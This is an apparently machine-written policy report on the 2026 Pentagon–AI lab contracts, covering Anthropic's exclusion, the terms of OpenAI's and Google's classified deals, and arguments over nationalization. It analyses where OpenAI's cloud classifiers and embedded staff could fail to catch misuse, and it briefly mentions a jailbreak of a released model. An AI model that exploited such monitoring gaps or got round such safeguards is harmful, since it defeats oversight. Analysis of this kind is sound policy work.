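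Another official at the same conference told Vincent that work that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes at home with Claude. The official mostly blamed the government's software, which couldn't, for example, connect to an email inbox.

Michael also conceded a mistake unrelated to the dispute. The Pentagon had been "solely reliant on one model" and would have been in trouble if that model had fallen behind. Any sole supplier could have caused the same disruption by going bankrupt or raising its price.

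Other officials wanted more of Anthropic's technology. In April the company announced Mythos, a new model it was offering for cybersecurity defense. On April 17, Amodei and senior White House officials discussed working together on it. According to news reports that Anthropic submitted to the court, NASA and the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, began deploying Mythos around then.

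The disagreement inside the administration lasted into the fall. *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* (Curi, 2026) reported on September 3 that a senior Pentagon official had restated the ban after remarks by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. A few weeks later, GSA signed its new discount deal with Anthropic for civilian agencies.

### Who had the leverage?

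The 2025 agreement gave the Pentagon almost no leverage over Anthropic, because the CDAO had obligated only about $2 million under it, which the company could easily do without. Hegseth's threat was serious because it also affected Anthropic's other customers. A large company that sells to the Pentagon and uses Claude would give up Claude before its Pentagon business.

Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". More than 100 business customers told the company they were worried about the government's actions. One partner, with a contract worth millions of dollars a year, switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. These figures come from Anthropic's own evidence in a lawsuit, so they may be overstated. The government's lawyers pointed out that the company's revenue kept growing in the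 spring. But by then Lin had blocked most of the measures, so nobody knows how much damage a lasting boycott would have done.

Some of the pressure remains even without a legal boycott. The surviving designation keeps Claude out of Pentagon systems, even when a contractor would supply it. Goodwin noted that neither law covers a contractor's internal use of Claude or its unrelated business with Anthropic. But after the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to consider whether to drop Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. A cautious company may well drop Claude to avoid a dispute with its largest customer.

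Anthropic had temporary leverage because the military depended on its model, had just gone to war, and still needed about seven months to replace it. If Claude had been the only good model available, Hegseth would have had to accept the limits or try to force the company to drop them. But three other suppliers were willing to sign, so he could do without Anthropic. The company did better with civilian agencies, where few officials were in dispute with it and some preferred its product.

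Each side got part of what it wanted. Anthropic kept its two limits and still has a large business. The Pentagon has suppliers that accept lawful use as the standard, but it can't use one of the best models for most of its work. The limits now restrain the military very little because they apply only to a model it has mostly stopped using.

A smaller company would probably have given in. Anthropic had plenty of commercial revenue, could pay for two lawsuits at once, and won an injunction before the worst losses arrived. A startup that earned half its income from defense contractors might not have survived the 27 days between the ban and Lin's first ruling, or might have accepted the Pentagon's terms on February 27 to avoid that risk. Trade associations told Lin that their members feared being treated the same way, without any findings or process.

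It is less clear what the Pentagon gained by punishing Anthropic instead of just no longer buying from it. Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, told the Washington judges in May that the government could decline to buy Claude if it didn't meet the government's needs, Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reported. The Pentagon argued in the California case that this would not keep Claude out of products its contractors supply. That is a reasonable concern, but Michael hadn't raised it in his memo, and Lin thought ordinary procurement rules could deal with subcontractors. The main additional effect of the punishment was probably to show other companies what can happen if they refuse.

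## The 2026 agreements for classified networks

Until late February 2026, Claude was the only frontier model on the systems the US military uses for its most sensitive intelligence work, weapons development and battlefield operations, according to Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026). By May 1 the Pentagon had announced agreements with eight other companies to put AI on its classified networks. OpenAI has published more of its terms than any other supplier, and Google's terms appear to be looser than OpenAI's. The Pentagon has not disclosed what it is paying.

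### From prototypes to secret networks

According to The Intercept, the tools now running on classified networks are based on the prototypes that the labs agreed to build in 2025. OpenAI's classified deal was an amended version of its prototype contract, so the Pentagon did not have to start a new purchase. The legal form also affects the limits on use, because in an other transaction agreement, according to Lawfare, the restrictions and the procedure for settling disputes are whatever the two sides negotiate. OpenAI has published some of the restrictions but no dispute procedure.

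xAI signed first. A defense official confirmed to Axios on February 23 that the company would allow Grok on classified systems under the "all lawful use" standard, which Anthropic was refusing. xAI was by then part of Elon Musk's rocket company, since SpaceX had announced on February 2 that it was acquiring the lab, as Tamsut (2026), in *Elon Musk-owned SpaceX acquires his xAI*, reported. The Pentagon's later announcements therefore list SpaceX and don't mention xAI.

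On February 23, the day Axios confirmed the xAI deal, one of the outlet's sources said OpenAI was "not close" to an agreement. The Pentagon had just revived talks with OpenAI because it might soon lose Claude. OpenAI signed on February 27, within hours of the ban on Anthropic. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote to staff the following week that the company "shouldn't have rushed" to get the agreement out.

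### OpenAI's clauses

OpenAI published part of the contract on February 28, along with three "red lines": no mass domestic surveillance, no directing autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions such as a "social credit" system that scores citizens. The company stated these limits without exceptions, but the contract begins by permitting use of the system "for all lawful purposes", and each limit that follows depends on existing rules.

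The weapons clause forbids the Pentagon to use the system to "independently direct autonomous weapons" wherever law, regulation or Pentagon policy "requires human control". They may rarely require it. No law prohibits the department from using lethal autonomous weapons in war, as Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) pointed out in a July letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. The main policy, Directive 3000.09, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander who sends a drone to attack any enemy radar that switches on within a certain area might meet that standard without approving each strike. The clause also requires rigorous testing of AI in such weapons, which the directive already required.

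Bloomberg's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* (2026) similarly noted that Altman's promise of "human responsibility for the use of force" is very close to existing policy. It also reported that OpenAI was already on a team in a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice-controlled drone swarms. OpenAI's models would turn an operator's spoken commands into digital instructions, which the company said complied with its usage policy. A model that passes on a person's orders isn't independently directing a weapon, so the project shows that the clause leaves a lot of weapons work open.

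The clause on automated decisions has the same structure. It covers high-stakes decisions that a human must approve "under the same authorities". If no existing rule requires a person to approve a decision, the clause doesn't require it either.

The surveillance clause requires the Pentagon, when it handles private information for intelligence purposes, to comply with the Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches, and with the National Security Act of 1947 and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978. The Pentagon must also follow Executive Order 12333, the main presidential order on intelligence collection, and its own directives that require a defined foreign intelligence purpose. The contract rules out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, as well as domestic law enforcement except where the Posse Comitatus Act, which restricts the use of troops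 as police, and other laws allow it.

The digital rights group EFF asked what "unconstrained" means and who decides. According to Glover's *Is OpenAI’s Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?* (2026), Sarah Shoker, who used to run OpenAI's geopolitics team, thought such wording was meant to give the company's leaders flexibility. The executive order was another weak point because, as Mike Masnick, founder of the blog Techdirt, noted, it lets the government tap communications lines abroad even when they carry Americans' messages.

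The February text also didn't close the legal gap that had worried Anthropic: agencies can buy Americans' personal data from brokers. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology said in *OpenAI’s Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance* (Nolan, 2026) that no law currently stops agencies from using AI to analyze that data in bulk.

### The March amendment

The public reacted badly to OpenAI's deal. Glover reported that removals of the ChatGPT app rose by nearly 300% within days and that Claude was the most downloaded app in the country for a while. Altman conceded that the deal had "looked opportunistic and sloppy", and on March 2 OpenAI and the Pentagon added two clauses to it.

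Since March, OpenAI's contract has provided that the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". The Pentagon accepts in the contract that this prohibits deliberately tracking or monitoring Americans, including with personal data it has bought. Buying the data is legal, so a promise not to use it for tracking Americans goes further than the statutes do. The criticism that the contract merely restates the law has therefore been too strong since March, at least on surveillance.

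Tech Policy Press identified a weakness in the new clauses' use of the words "intentionally" and "deliberate". If a military analyst bought location records for ten million phones and asked the model to find everyone who had visited a foreign arms dealer, the model would have to search all the records, including those of many Americans. The Pentagon could argue that it was deliberately tracking only the dealer's contacts and examined everyone else's movements incidentally. The published wording doesn't settle whether the search would be a breach.

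OpenAI also announced that the Pentagon had "affirmed" that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would not use the company's services without a new agreement. This exclusion isn't in either of the two clauses. It may be elsewhere in the contract, or it may be a separate assurance, which would be harder to enforce.

Excluding those agencies also doesn't exclude intelligence work. Katrina Mulligan, who heads OpenAI's national security partnerships, told a colleague that the contract didn't cover the intelligence community's work under Title 50 of the U.S. Code, which governs intelligence gathering and covert action. Military operations come under Title 10. Work under the two titles can look much alike, and the Defense Intelligence Agency does both. Jain thought the exclusion reduced the problem but didn't solve it, because a command could analyze the same purchased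 data to support a military operation.

The amendment did not satisfy everyone at the company. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led its robotics and consumer hardware work, resigned on March 7. She said that surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorization "deserved more deliberation than they got".

### Can the Pentagon change the rules?

Contract limits tied to Pentagon policy could loosen if the policy changes, and Hegseth could rewrite Directive 3000.09. OpenAI replied that its contract refers to the surveillance and weapons rules "as they exist today", so later changes would not loosen its limits. Jain saw nothing in the published language that would keep the limits fixed.

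The text gives OpenAI some support, because the weapons clause cites the directive by its date, January 25, 2023, which suggests that the parties meant that version. But the date appears only in the testing requirement. The sentence on human control refers to law, regulation and policy without a date, and the surveillance clause refers to "applicable" directives, which would normally include new ones. Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use* quotes OpenAI's national security lead as saying that the company "intended" the phrase to mean the law at the time of signing. A sentence in the contract fixing that date would be much better evidence, but OpenAI hasn't published one.

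Who interprets the rules also matters. Dave Kasten, head of policy at the research group Palisade, wrote that every bad intelligence scandal of the past 30 years had a legal memo behind it. Government lawyers don't approve everything, but OpenAI would usually learn of a doubtful interpretation late, if at all.

The Pentagon offered Anthropic terms that included some of the company's own language on surveillance and autonomy, a person familiar with the talks told Bloomberg. Anthropic declined to sign partly because it thought the department could still set those restrictions aside when it saw fit.

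### OpenAI's technical controls

OpenAI's main answer to its critics was that the contract is only one layer of protection. Mulligan wrote that technical controls "are often more reliable than contract clauses anyway". OpenAI runs the model in the cloud, keeps "full discretion" over the safety stack, and can update the classifiers. It said this arrangement would let it verify independently that nobody crossed its red lines. If a classifier catches a forbidden request, it can block the answer immediately, whereas someone has to discover a breach of contract before anyone can act on it. Anthropic had no comparable way to enforce its limits.

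The classifiers will enforce some limits better than others. A request to design a nerve agent is fairly easy to recognize, but surveillance is harder because the legality of a search may depend on facts that aren't in the request. In the arms dealer example, the model might receive only a table of numbered phones, times and coordinates. Neither the model nor a classifier could determine from it which phones belonged to Americans or whether the search had a proper foreign intelligence purpose.

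Running only in the cloud is a stronger safeguard against some weapons. OpenAI will not install its models on "edge" devices, such as the computer inside a drone, and argues that fully autonomous weapons would need this. A drone that has lost its data link could not use a model in the cloud. But a source told The Verge, in comments Glover cites, that large models in the cloud can do much of the work before a strike, including identifying and tracking targets. The source added that mass surveillance would happen in the cloud anyway because it needs so much data. Bloomberg noted that operators can still cut off a cloud system more easily than one on an edge device if something goes wrong.

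It is also unclear whether OpenAI's discretion extends to blocking lawful requests. If it does, OpenAI has more practical power over operations than Anthropic's contract terms gave Anthropic, and a commander could have a request blocked in the middle of an attack. The Pentagon had objected to this kind of dependence on a supplier. If OpenAI can block only unlawful requests, its controls enforce the Pentagon's reading of the law.

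Mulligan's account favors the first reading. She wrote that the Pentagon had told OpenAI it could build the model however it wanted and decide what the model would refuse, as long as the company didn't govern military decisions through usage policies. She also wrote that the department "was not asking us to modify how our models behave". That statement is hard to reconcile with the disputed "Mission Models" clause that The Intercept published, even if OpenAI rejected the wording, as it says it did. Mulligan may have meant only the final talks on classified use, but the Pentagon had evidently been interested in how the models behaved.

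OpenAI said it could terminate the contract if the Pentagon broke the agreement. That would be a drastic step, because the government had just punished a competitor for refusing terms. OpenAI would probably be more willing to adjust a classifier quietly than to end the contract, so the technical controls matter more than the right to terminate.

OpenAI's reply is fairly convincing for crude misuse and for weapons that have to work without a connection. It is much weaker for the analysis of bulk data, because enforcement there depends on people who know what the data is and why someone wants it searched, and at OpenAI only the cleared staff might know this.

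### OpenAI staff inside the military

OpenAI promised that cleared "forward-deployed" engineers would help the government use the system and that cleared safety and alignment researchers would be "in the loop". Under the February 27 amendment that The Intercept obtained, OpenAI is to embed the engineers in the military to help government employees set up and use its AI. They can go to "warfighting support settings", including combatant commands, the headquarters that direct American operations in a region such as the Middle East or a field such as cyber warfare. They can also go to the parts of the Army, Navy and other services that work under those commands.

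An engineer in a command's headquarters would probably notice misuse, such as officers feeding American phone records into the model, sooner than a manager in San Francisco. But the engineer's job is to make the system useful to those same officers, and objecting would make that job harder. Secrecy rules would also prevent the engineer from discussing the details with colleagues who lack clearance. The public text does not specify whether an engineer who suspects a breach must report it, or to whom.

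The safety researchers have less of a conflict, because their job is not to serve a particular unit. OpenAI hasn't disclosed how many there are, what they can see, or whether they can block a use on their own. "In the loop" could mean reviewing live requests or helping to improve the next version of the model.

The answers may be in the amendment's "System Oversight" section, but the government blacked out all of it. The title could refer to OpenAI supervising how the military uses the model, or to the military supervising a system that OpenAI runs. The documents The Intercept has received on Google and xAI contain no such section. This is weak evidence that those companies' terms differ from OpenAI's, because in September the news site was still waiting for their contracts for classified networks.

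### Google's terms

Google agreed to classified use of Gemini in the last week of April. The Information first reported the deal, and a source confirmed its "all lawful use" standard to Axios (*Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal*, 2026). According to Built In's *Google Is Deepening Its AI Ties With the Pentagon*, Google confirmed that the contract exists but hasn't commented on its details. The public therefore knows its terms only from press reports.

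Google's contract reportedly states that Gemini "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without proper human supervision and control. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) cites legal experts who say this wording doesn't oblige the Pentagon to do anything. Contracts usually use "should not" to express a wish and "shall not", the wording in OpenAI's March amendment, to impose a duty. According to Tom's Hardware, Google's contract also denies the company any right to "veto lawful government operational decision-making".

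Google must also help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research organization LawAI, took this to mean that Google has to remove any safeguard that stops the government from doing something lawful. OpenAI, by contrast, says it has full control of its safeguards. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a professor at the University of Cambridge, called Google's agreement "strictly weaker" on the available evidence. Bullock cautioned that OpenAI had published only part of its contract and that the rest might undermine its assurances.

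Google's terms avoid one practical problem with OpenAI's by giving an officer whose lawful request is blocked by mistake a contractual right to get the filter changed. But this also means Google can't use its filters to enforce limits that the Pentagon rejects. A Google spokesperson told Axios that the company remained committed to the principle that AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Under the reported terms, Google would mostly have to rely on the Pentagon to share that commitment.

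### The objections of Google's employees

On April 27, during the talks, Google employees published a letter asking chief executive Sundar Pichai to refuse classified military work. More than 600 people signed, including more than 20 directors and vice presidents, according to AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026). By early May, a researcher at Google DeepMind, the division that builds Gemini, told Nolan that about 1,000 people had signed.

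Google staff argued in the letter that AI systems can centralize power and "do make mistakes", according to Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026). Their most practical objection was about monitoring. The Next Web's *Google’s AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work* reported that because classified networks are "air-gapped", or physically cut off from the internet, Google would have no way to see how the military used Gemini, and "trust us" would be the only safeguard. This objection seems right for staff outside the network, but a lab can partly answer it by placing its own employees with security clearances inside, as OpenAI has promised to do. Google hasn't announced anything similar.

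Alex Turner, a DeepMind research scientist, wrote that he had spent two months trying to prevent the deal and called its terms "shameful". The anonymous researcher was less worried about immediate use in weapons, since models like Gemini are too large and slow to run on a drone. He feared that once several labs had handed over general-purpose models with few constraints, it would be hard to negotiate tighter terms for the more capable systems that followed.

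Google signed anyway and told staff in a memo that it "proudly" works with the military. In 2018, protests over Project Maven had led it to let that contract lapse. A former employee who resigned over Maven told Nolan that layoffs had since weakened workers' bargaining position, and that Google had shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made organizing harder. Management also had better arguments in 2026, because OpenAI and xAI had already accepted similar terms and a refusal would not have kept AI off classified networks. Anthropic's treatment also showed what could happen to a company that refused.

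Internal objections may still affect particular projects. Google withdrew from the drone swarm contest in February after an ethics review, while OpenAI and xAI stayed in. No public evidence shows that employees caused the withdrawal. Google can apparently still choose which weapons projects its engineers join, even though it has given up most of its say over how the Pentagon uses Gemini.

### The May 1 announcement

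The Pentagon named seven companies on May 1: OpenAI, Google, SpaceX, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia and Reflection. It added Oracle a few hours later, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI on its classified networks* (2026). The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* now lists all eight and describes the purpose as "lawful operational use". The companies' products are to run at Impact Level 6 and Level 7, a semi-official name for the most highly classified systems.

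The change was more gradual than the announcement made it look. OpenAI, xAI and Google already had agreements, and a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some of the other companies were still finalizing the details. Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle run large cloud businesses, and Nvidia makes the chips that most AI models run on, so the eight companies are not all simply competitors to Claude.

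The unusual choice is Reflection, an Nvidia-backed startup that plans to offer open models but had not publicly released one when it got the agreement. Warren asked the Pentagon why it had picked the company. Under Secretary Emil Michael told CNBC that using open-source AI was a new effort for the department and that relying on any one partner was "irresponsible". Open models would help the Pentagon avoid such reliance, because it could run and modify them on its own computers without the supplier's help. That would also leave the supplier unable to enforce any limits on their use.

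The agreements may also have been meant to pressure Anthropic. Warren cited a New York Times report that officials hoped the new deals would persuade the company to accept the Pentagon's standard. With eight suppliers signed up, Anthropic could no longer count on the military needing its model enough to grant it an exception.

The Pentagon didn't disclose how much, if anything, it would pay the eight companies, or when their products would be available. The recorded total for OpenAI's prototype agreement had barely changed by the end of March, so the public record doesn't show any significant payment for classified use. The cloud companies might earn more from hosting the models than the labs do from supplying them, but this is a guess.

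No exclusivity terms are public. The Pentagon said it wanted to prevent "vendor lock", and OpenAI had asked it to offer the same terms to every lab. OpenAI's published clauses do not prevent it from selling to other customers or the Pentagon from buying from other suppliers.

| Supplier | Usage limits | Who enforces them | Staff inside the military | What is public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | All lawful purposes, with clauses on surveillance, autonomous weapons and high-stakes decisions | OpenAI, through its safety controls and cleared staff; the Pentagon's own lawyers | Engineers, who may go to combatant commands; cleared safety researchers | Selected clauses and a redacted amendment |
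| Google | Any lawful purpose; surveillance and some autonomous weapons "should not" be among the uses | Mainly the Pentagon, which can have Google's filters changed | Not known | Press reports of some terms |
| xAI (SpaceX) | All lawful use | Not known | Not known for this agreement | The standard, confirmed by a defense official |
| Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia, Oracle, Reflection | Lawful operational use | Not known | Not known | The Pentagon's announcement |

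Congress had little more information than the public. In her July letter, Warren wrote that the Pentagon had given lawmakers no details of the contracts beyond the lawful use standard. She asked for the full text of all eight contracts, and asked whether their terms were identical and whether any company had received an offer that Anthropic had not. The last question matters for judging Anthropic's exclusion, because if the Pentagon later accepted limits from another lab that it had refused from Anthropic, its argument that no supplier may impose such limits would be much weaker.

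Because the contracts allow any lawful use, Congress could tighten all of them by changing the law. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed a "five-second rule" for AI weapons, to give a human operator at least a few seconds to consider a strike before approving it. Another group, the Future of Life Institute, wanted better testing before the military deploys AI and more openness about the companies' dealings with the Pentagon. At the end of April, Axios reported that Congress was far from passing any such limits, although supporters hoped to add some to the annual defense policy bill.

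## Arguments over whether contracting amounts to state control

By May 2026, eight companies had agreed to put AI on the Pentagon's classified networks for any lawful use, and the government had tried to shut Anthropic out of federal business for refusing that standard. Some observers think contracts backed by threats are already a soft form of nationalization, while others see a large customer buying software from private companies that compete for its orders. Critics of the industry worry instead that the labs are gaining power over the state. Others see the contracts as an early stage and expect much stricter controls if AI becomes more dangerous or the military comes to depend on it.

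### Nationalization as a live proposal

Until 2026, it was mostly scenario writers who discussed nationalizing the labs. Hegseth's threat in February to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic helped change that. Fortune's AI editor speculated that carrying out the threat would have been "a sort of soft nationalization of Anthropic's production pipeline", according to Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*. OpenAI's Sam Altman, answering questions from the public on X, said he had felt the threat of nationalization behind many of them.

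In April, Anthropic gave its Mythos model only to selected partners. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* argues that a lab that does this has conceded the main premise of state control, that some models are too consequential to release like ordinary products. That goes a little far, since a company that holds back a dangerous product may also be showing that it can manage the danger itself. A similar concern appears in a draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn, which refers to "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" for superintelligence. The Cairo Review interprets this as contingency planning, not an immediate plan.

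The proposals became more concrete in June, when Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill that would take half the stock of the largest AI companies through a one-time tax, payable in shares, and put the proceeds in a public fund. Fortune (2026) reported that Altman had privately been suggesting a government stake to administration officials well before then. President Trump also showed interest in public stakes. In August, Schneier and Nathan Sanders (2026) argued in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* for public ownership if investors abandoned the two companies, so that the models could serve democratic values instead of corporate profits.

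Most of these plans are about who owns the labs and who gets the profits, whereas the Pentagon and Anthropic fought over who decides how a model is used. A passive public fund could hold half of OpenAI's shares and collect the dividends without changing the company's military contracts. Hegseth tried to change Anthropic's terms even though the Pentagon owned no shares in the company.

### Has soft nationalization already happened?

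The Cairo Review gives the fullest argument that contracting has amounted to state control. On this view, control depends on who can see a model before release, who can delay or restrict it, and who decides which uses are acceptable, rather than on who owns the lab. By this account, the government has gained power in all of these areas while the labs have stayed private.

Some of the evidence comes from outside Pentagon contracts. An executive order in June 2026 rejected a licensing system for frontier models but created a voluntary arrangement for labs to give the government 30 days of access before release, with classified testing and promises of confidentiality. Several AI executives reportedly believe that officials now expect early access and continuous consultation around every major launch. If so, labs are under pressure to take part, much as Anthropic was under pressure to accept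 Hegseth's offer.

The government also intervened directly in a commercial release when it had Anthropic temporarily restrict access to Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5. Officials believed they knew of a way to "jailbreak" the model, or get around its safeguards. Amazon's cloud business had reportedly alerted them. Anthropic said the government had given no specifics and that the problem was too limited to justify broad restrictions. Nobody seems to have known in advance who had the authority to decide, so the agencies, Amazon's cloud business and the White House worked out a procedure as they went along.

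This episode is better evidence of state control than anything in the published Pentagon contracts. A customer can refuse to buy a product, but it can't normally stop everyone else from using it. The restriction was temporary, though, and a government can pull an unsafe car or medicine off the market without taking over its maker.

The Anthropic dispute is weaker evidence of soft nationalization than it first appears. If the term means making a company do what the state wants, the attempt failed, because Anthropic kept its two limits. The supply-chain risk designation excluded Claude from military systems, which left Hegseth with less influence over the model than he had as a customer. The pressure may have worked better on other companies watching the dispute. Google reportedly agreed to adjust its safety filters at the government's request, which gives the Pentagon influence over how a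 product behaves. But Google might have accepted the same terms without that pressure, to win the business.

The label fits poorly when a government uses only one mild form of influence, as its proponents conceded in 2024. By the summer of 2026 the government was using several, including early access to models, pressure on releases and terms that override suppliers' rules, so the label is more reasonable than it was when the CDAO signed its prototype agreements. It is still misleading about research, since there is no public evidence that officials choose what a lab trains next.

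### The case for an ordinary purchase

The Pentagon describes itself as a customer that wants several suppliers and no lock-in. Much of the record fits that description. The labs remain private and compete with one another, and none of the published terms gives the government exclusive rights to a model.

Military funding for AI software also looks ordinary. According to *The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem* (Lackey, 2026), most of it comes from operations and maintenance accounts, which also pay for training and repairs. The war with Iran had drained those accounts by the summer. In June a presidential memorandum directed the whole national security establishment to adopt AI faster. The White House then asked Congress for $87.6 billion in emergency money, but the request had no dedicated line for AI software. The closest item was $5.1 billion for "cybersecurity and autonomy",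 with no detail on what it would buy.

Lackey works for Onebrief, which sells AI planning software to the military, and was arguing for more of this money. But the missing budget line is a matter of record. A commander who has to choose between a software subscription and flight hours is like any buyer with a tight budget, which is hard to reconcile with the idea of a state absorbing the industry.

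The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, defines nationalization in a way that would mostly exclude government purchases. It uses "hard" nationalization to mean outright government ownership and "soft" nationalization to mean equity stakes and profit-sharing "partnerships". It opposes both and would address worries about AI through broad-based taxes or regulations that apply to everyone.

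R Street's main economic argument is that nobody knows in advance which companies and technical approaches will succeed. People find out by letting many of them compete, whereas a government that owns part of one company has a reason to protect it from the others. R Street's historical example is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which used to set airline routes and prices. The economist Alfred Kahn, whom President Carter appointed to reform the board, concluded that the industry had captured it so thoroughly that abolishing it was the only effective remedy.

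The R Street Institute also worries that a government shareholder could pressure an AI company to change what its model tells people about politics. The Trump administration has already acquired stakes or "golden shares" in a dozen companies, and it used its special rights in U.S. Steel to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. With similar rights in an AI lab, the administration might intervene in the lab's content policies. R Street quotes David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, warning that nationalization would accelerate a "corporate-government fusion we're already sliding toward".

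These are good reasons for caution about public shareholding, but they are also reasons not to treat procurement as harmless. R Street warns that companies would concentrate on pleasing politicians to keep their contracts. That can happen even when the government owns no stake, for instance through the political testing that GSA's AI clause allows. So the boundary between a purchase and a partnership is less clear than R Street's definition suggests.

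The ban on Anthropic is the bigger problem for the view that these deals are ordinary purchases. A dissatisfied customer stops buying, but Trump and Hegseth also tried to cut the company off from other agencies and from defense contractors, and the courts have blocked only part of this. The contracts can be normal even though the government has powers that no private buyer has.

### What the money is worth to a lab

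The direct payments are too small to explain the Pentagon's leverage. Spread over the prototype agreement's two years, the $2 million obligated to OpenAI is 0.01% of its mid-2025 revenue of about $10 billion a year, and the full $200 million would be 1%. For a lab with $30 billion in annual revenue, the shares would be about 0.003% and 0.3%. The full $200 million would reach 10% of annual revenue only for a company with revenue of $1 billion a year.

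The sums look even smaller next to the labs' spending. *How To Expropriate An Artificial Intelligence Oligarchy*, an essay in Forever Wars, a newsletter critical of the national security establishment, calls $200 million "chump change" and cites reporting that companies like OpenAI burn through tens of billions of dollars a year. Even at $10 billion a year, the full $200 million ceiling would cover about a week, and $2 million less than two hours.

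Anthropic, however, estimated that the government's measures against it could cost "multiple billions of dollars" in 2026 revenue. Even a $2 billion loss would be ten times the ceiling of its Pentagon agreement and a thousand times the amount obligated.

Most of the difference comes from other contractors. Suppose an aircraft manufacturer sells $5 billion worth of equipment to the Pentagon each year and pays a lab $10 million for help with writing software. If the Pentagon makes it choose, it will readily drop the lab, because its Pentagon sales are 500 times what it pays the lab. The lab then loses $10 million that never came from the Pentagon. If hundreds of contractors do the same, the lab can lose a great deal of revenue from a threat that costs the government almost nothing.

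Permits are another source of leverage. The labs need government support for chips, electricity, construction and access to foreign markets, as The Cairo Review points out. A six-month delay to a large data center could easily cost a lab more than its Pentagon agreement would ever earn. Some proposed data centers would stand on military bases, where the department is also the landlord. *Appropriators weigh in on data centers, minerals loan* (Picon, 2026) reports that House appropriators have added language to the defense spending bill requiring scrutiny of such projects. The measures against Anthropic in February and March did not involve permits, so this kind of pressure is more a plausible threat than an established practice.

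A lab's concern for its reputation can strengthen or weaken the government's leverage over it. A bank that sees a lab's model running on classified networks may reasonably conclude that the model is secure enough for customer accounts, and a formal finding that the lab is a security risk has the opposite effect. But many consumers dropped ChatGPT after OpenAI's classified deal. The government's threat to a lab's reputation is therefore strongest when the lab's customers are cautious companies that also do business with the government.

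### Are the labs steering the state?

The AI Now Institute sees the companies as the ones exercising influence. It argues that they present generous, unconditional government support as the only way to reach artificial general intelligence before China. Once officials accept the idea of an arms race, it says, any limit on the companies looks like an obstacle to national security, and even unpatriotic. The institute adds that promoting national monopolies has not reliably made countries more competitive.

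The 2025 agreements give this view some support, because the labs promised to advise the Pentagon on its AI strategy and to forecast the risks of their own future models. The June memorandum also called for faster adoption, which is close to what a supplier would have asked for. But lobbying by the labs may not explain that call, because officials who fear China have their own reasons for wanting better AI, and the war gave them more.

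Two other facts suggest that the labs' influence has limits. The Pentagon moved about 90% of its classified work off Claude within seven months, during a war, so its dependence on Anthropic proved temporary, though its dependence on frontier models in general is harder to reverse. The White House also left AI software out of its emergency request, which would be surprising if the industry were directing policy.

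The arms-race argument can also be used against the companies that make it. Forever Wars argues from the left that if AI is vital to national security, it is hard to explain why a few private owners should control it. Late in 2025, after OpenAI's finance chief had mentioned a government "backstop" for its infrastructure financing, Forever Wars expected the AI boom to collapse and the companies to ask for a rescue. It suggested the government could then use the Defense Production Act to impose contract prices "just pennies shy of confiscatory", or take the companies into receivership.

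That plan has serious legal problems. In 1952 the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills during the Korean War, and the act's requisition power expired the next year. Forever Wars admits that its proposal has little political support. The collapse had not come by August 2026, and Schneier and Sanders's case still depended on the markets rejecting the labs.

The Cairo Review reaches a similar conclusion by a very different argument. It supports Anthropic's warnings about catastrophic misuse, but objects to the company combining them with the claim that American labs must keep a decisive lead over China. The combination gives Beijing reason to treat the labs as part of an American security project, and gives both governments reason to pull their own labs closer. A lab that persuades officials of its strategic importance may therefore lose some independence.

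Altman's interest in a government stake is hard to classify for the same reason. A state that owned part of OpenAI would have more say over it, but would also be reluctant to let it fail and might favor it over competitors. R Street objects to proposals of this kind even when AI companies make them, because it expects companies with official protection to keep new rivals out.

### The request for a "sovereign AI arsenal"

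In April 2026 the Pentagon asked Congress for $46 billion to build its own AI computing infrastructure. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) lists the item as "Sovereign Artificial Intelligence (AI) Infrastructure", and the law firm Greenberg Traurig described it as a multiyear investment in a "sovereign AI arsenal". The amount is more than 57 times the combined ceiling of the four 2025 agreements.

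DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal* covers the AI Arsenal initiative, a $29.5 billion plan for secure data centers and the supercomputers to fill them. This is probably the largest part of the $46 billion. The department said it had been buying clusters of AI chips piecemeal, which was inefficient and too expensive to continue. It wanted a shared system that would include regional computing centers in the United States and abroad, some next to combatant commands, and containers of equipment that troops could take into the field. The government would own much of this, but part of the money would support facilities that contractors own and run.

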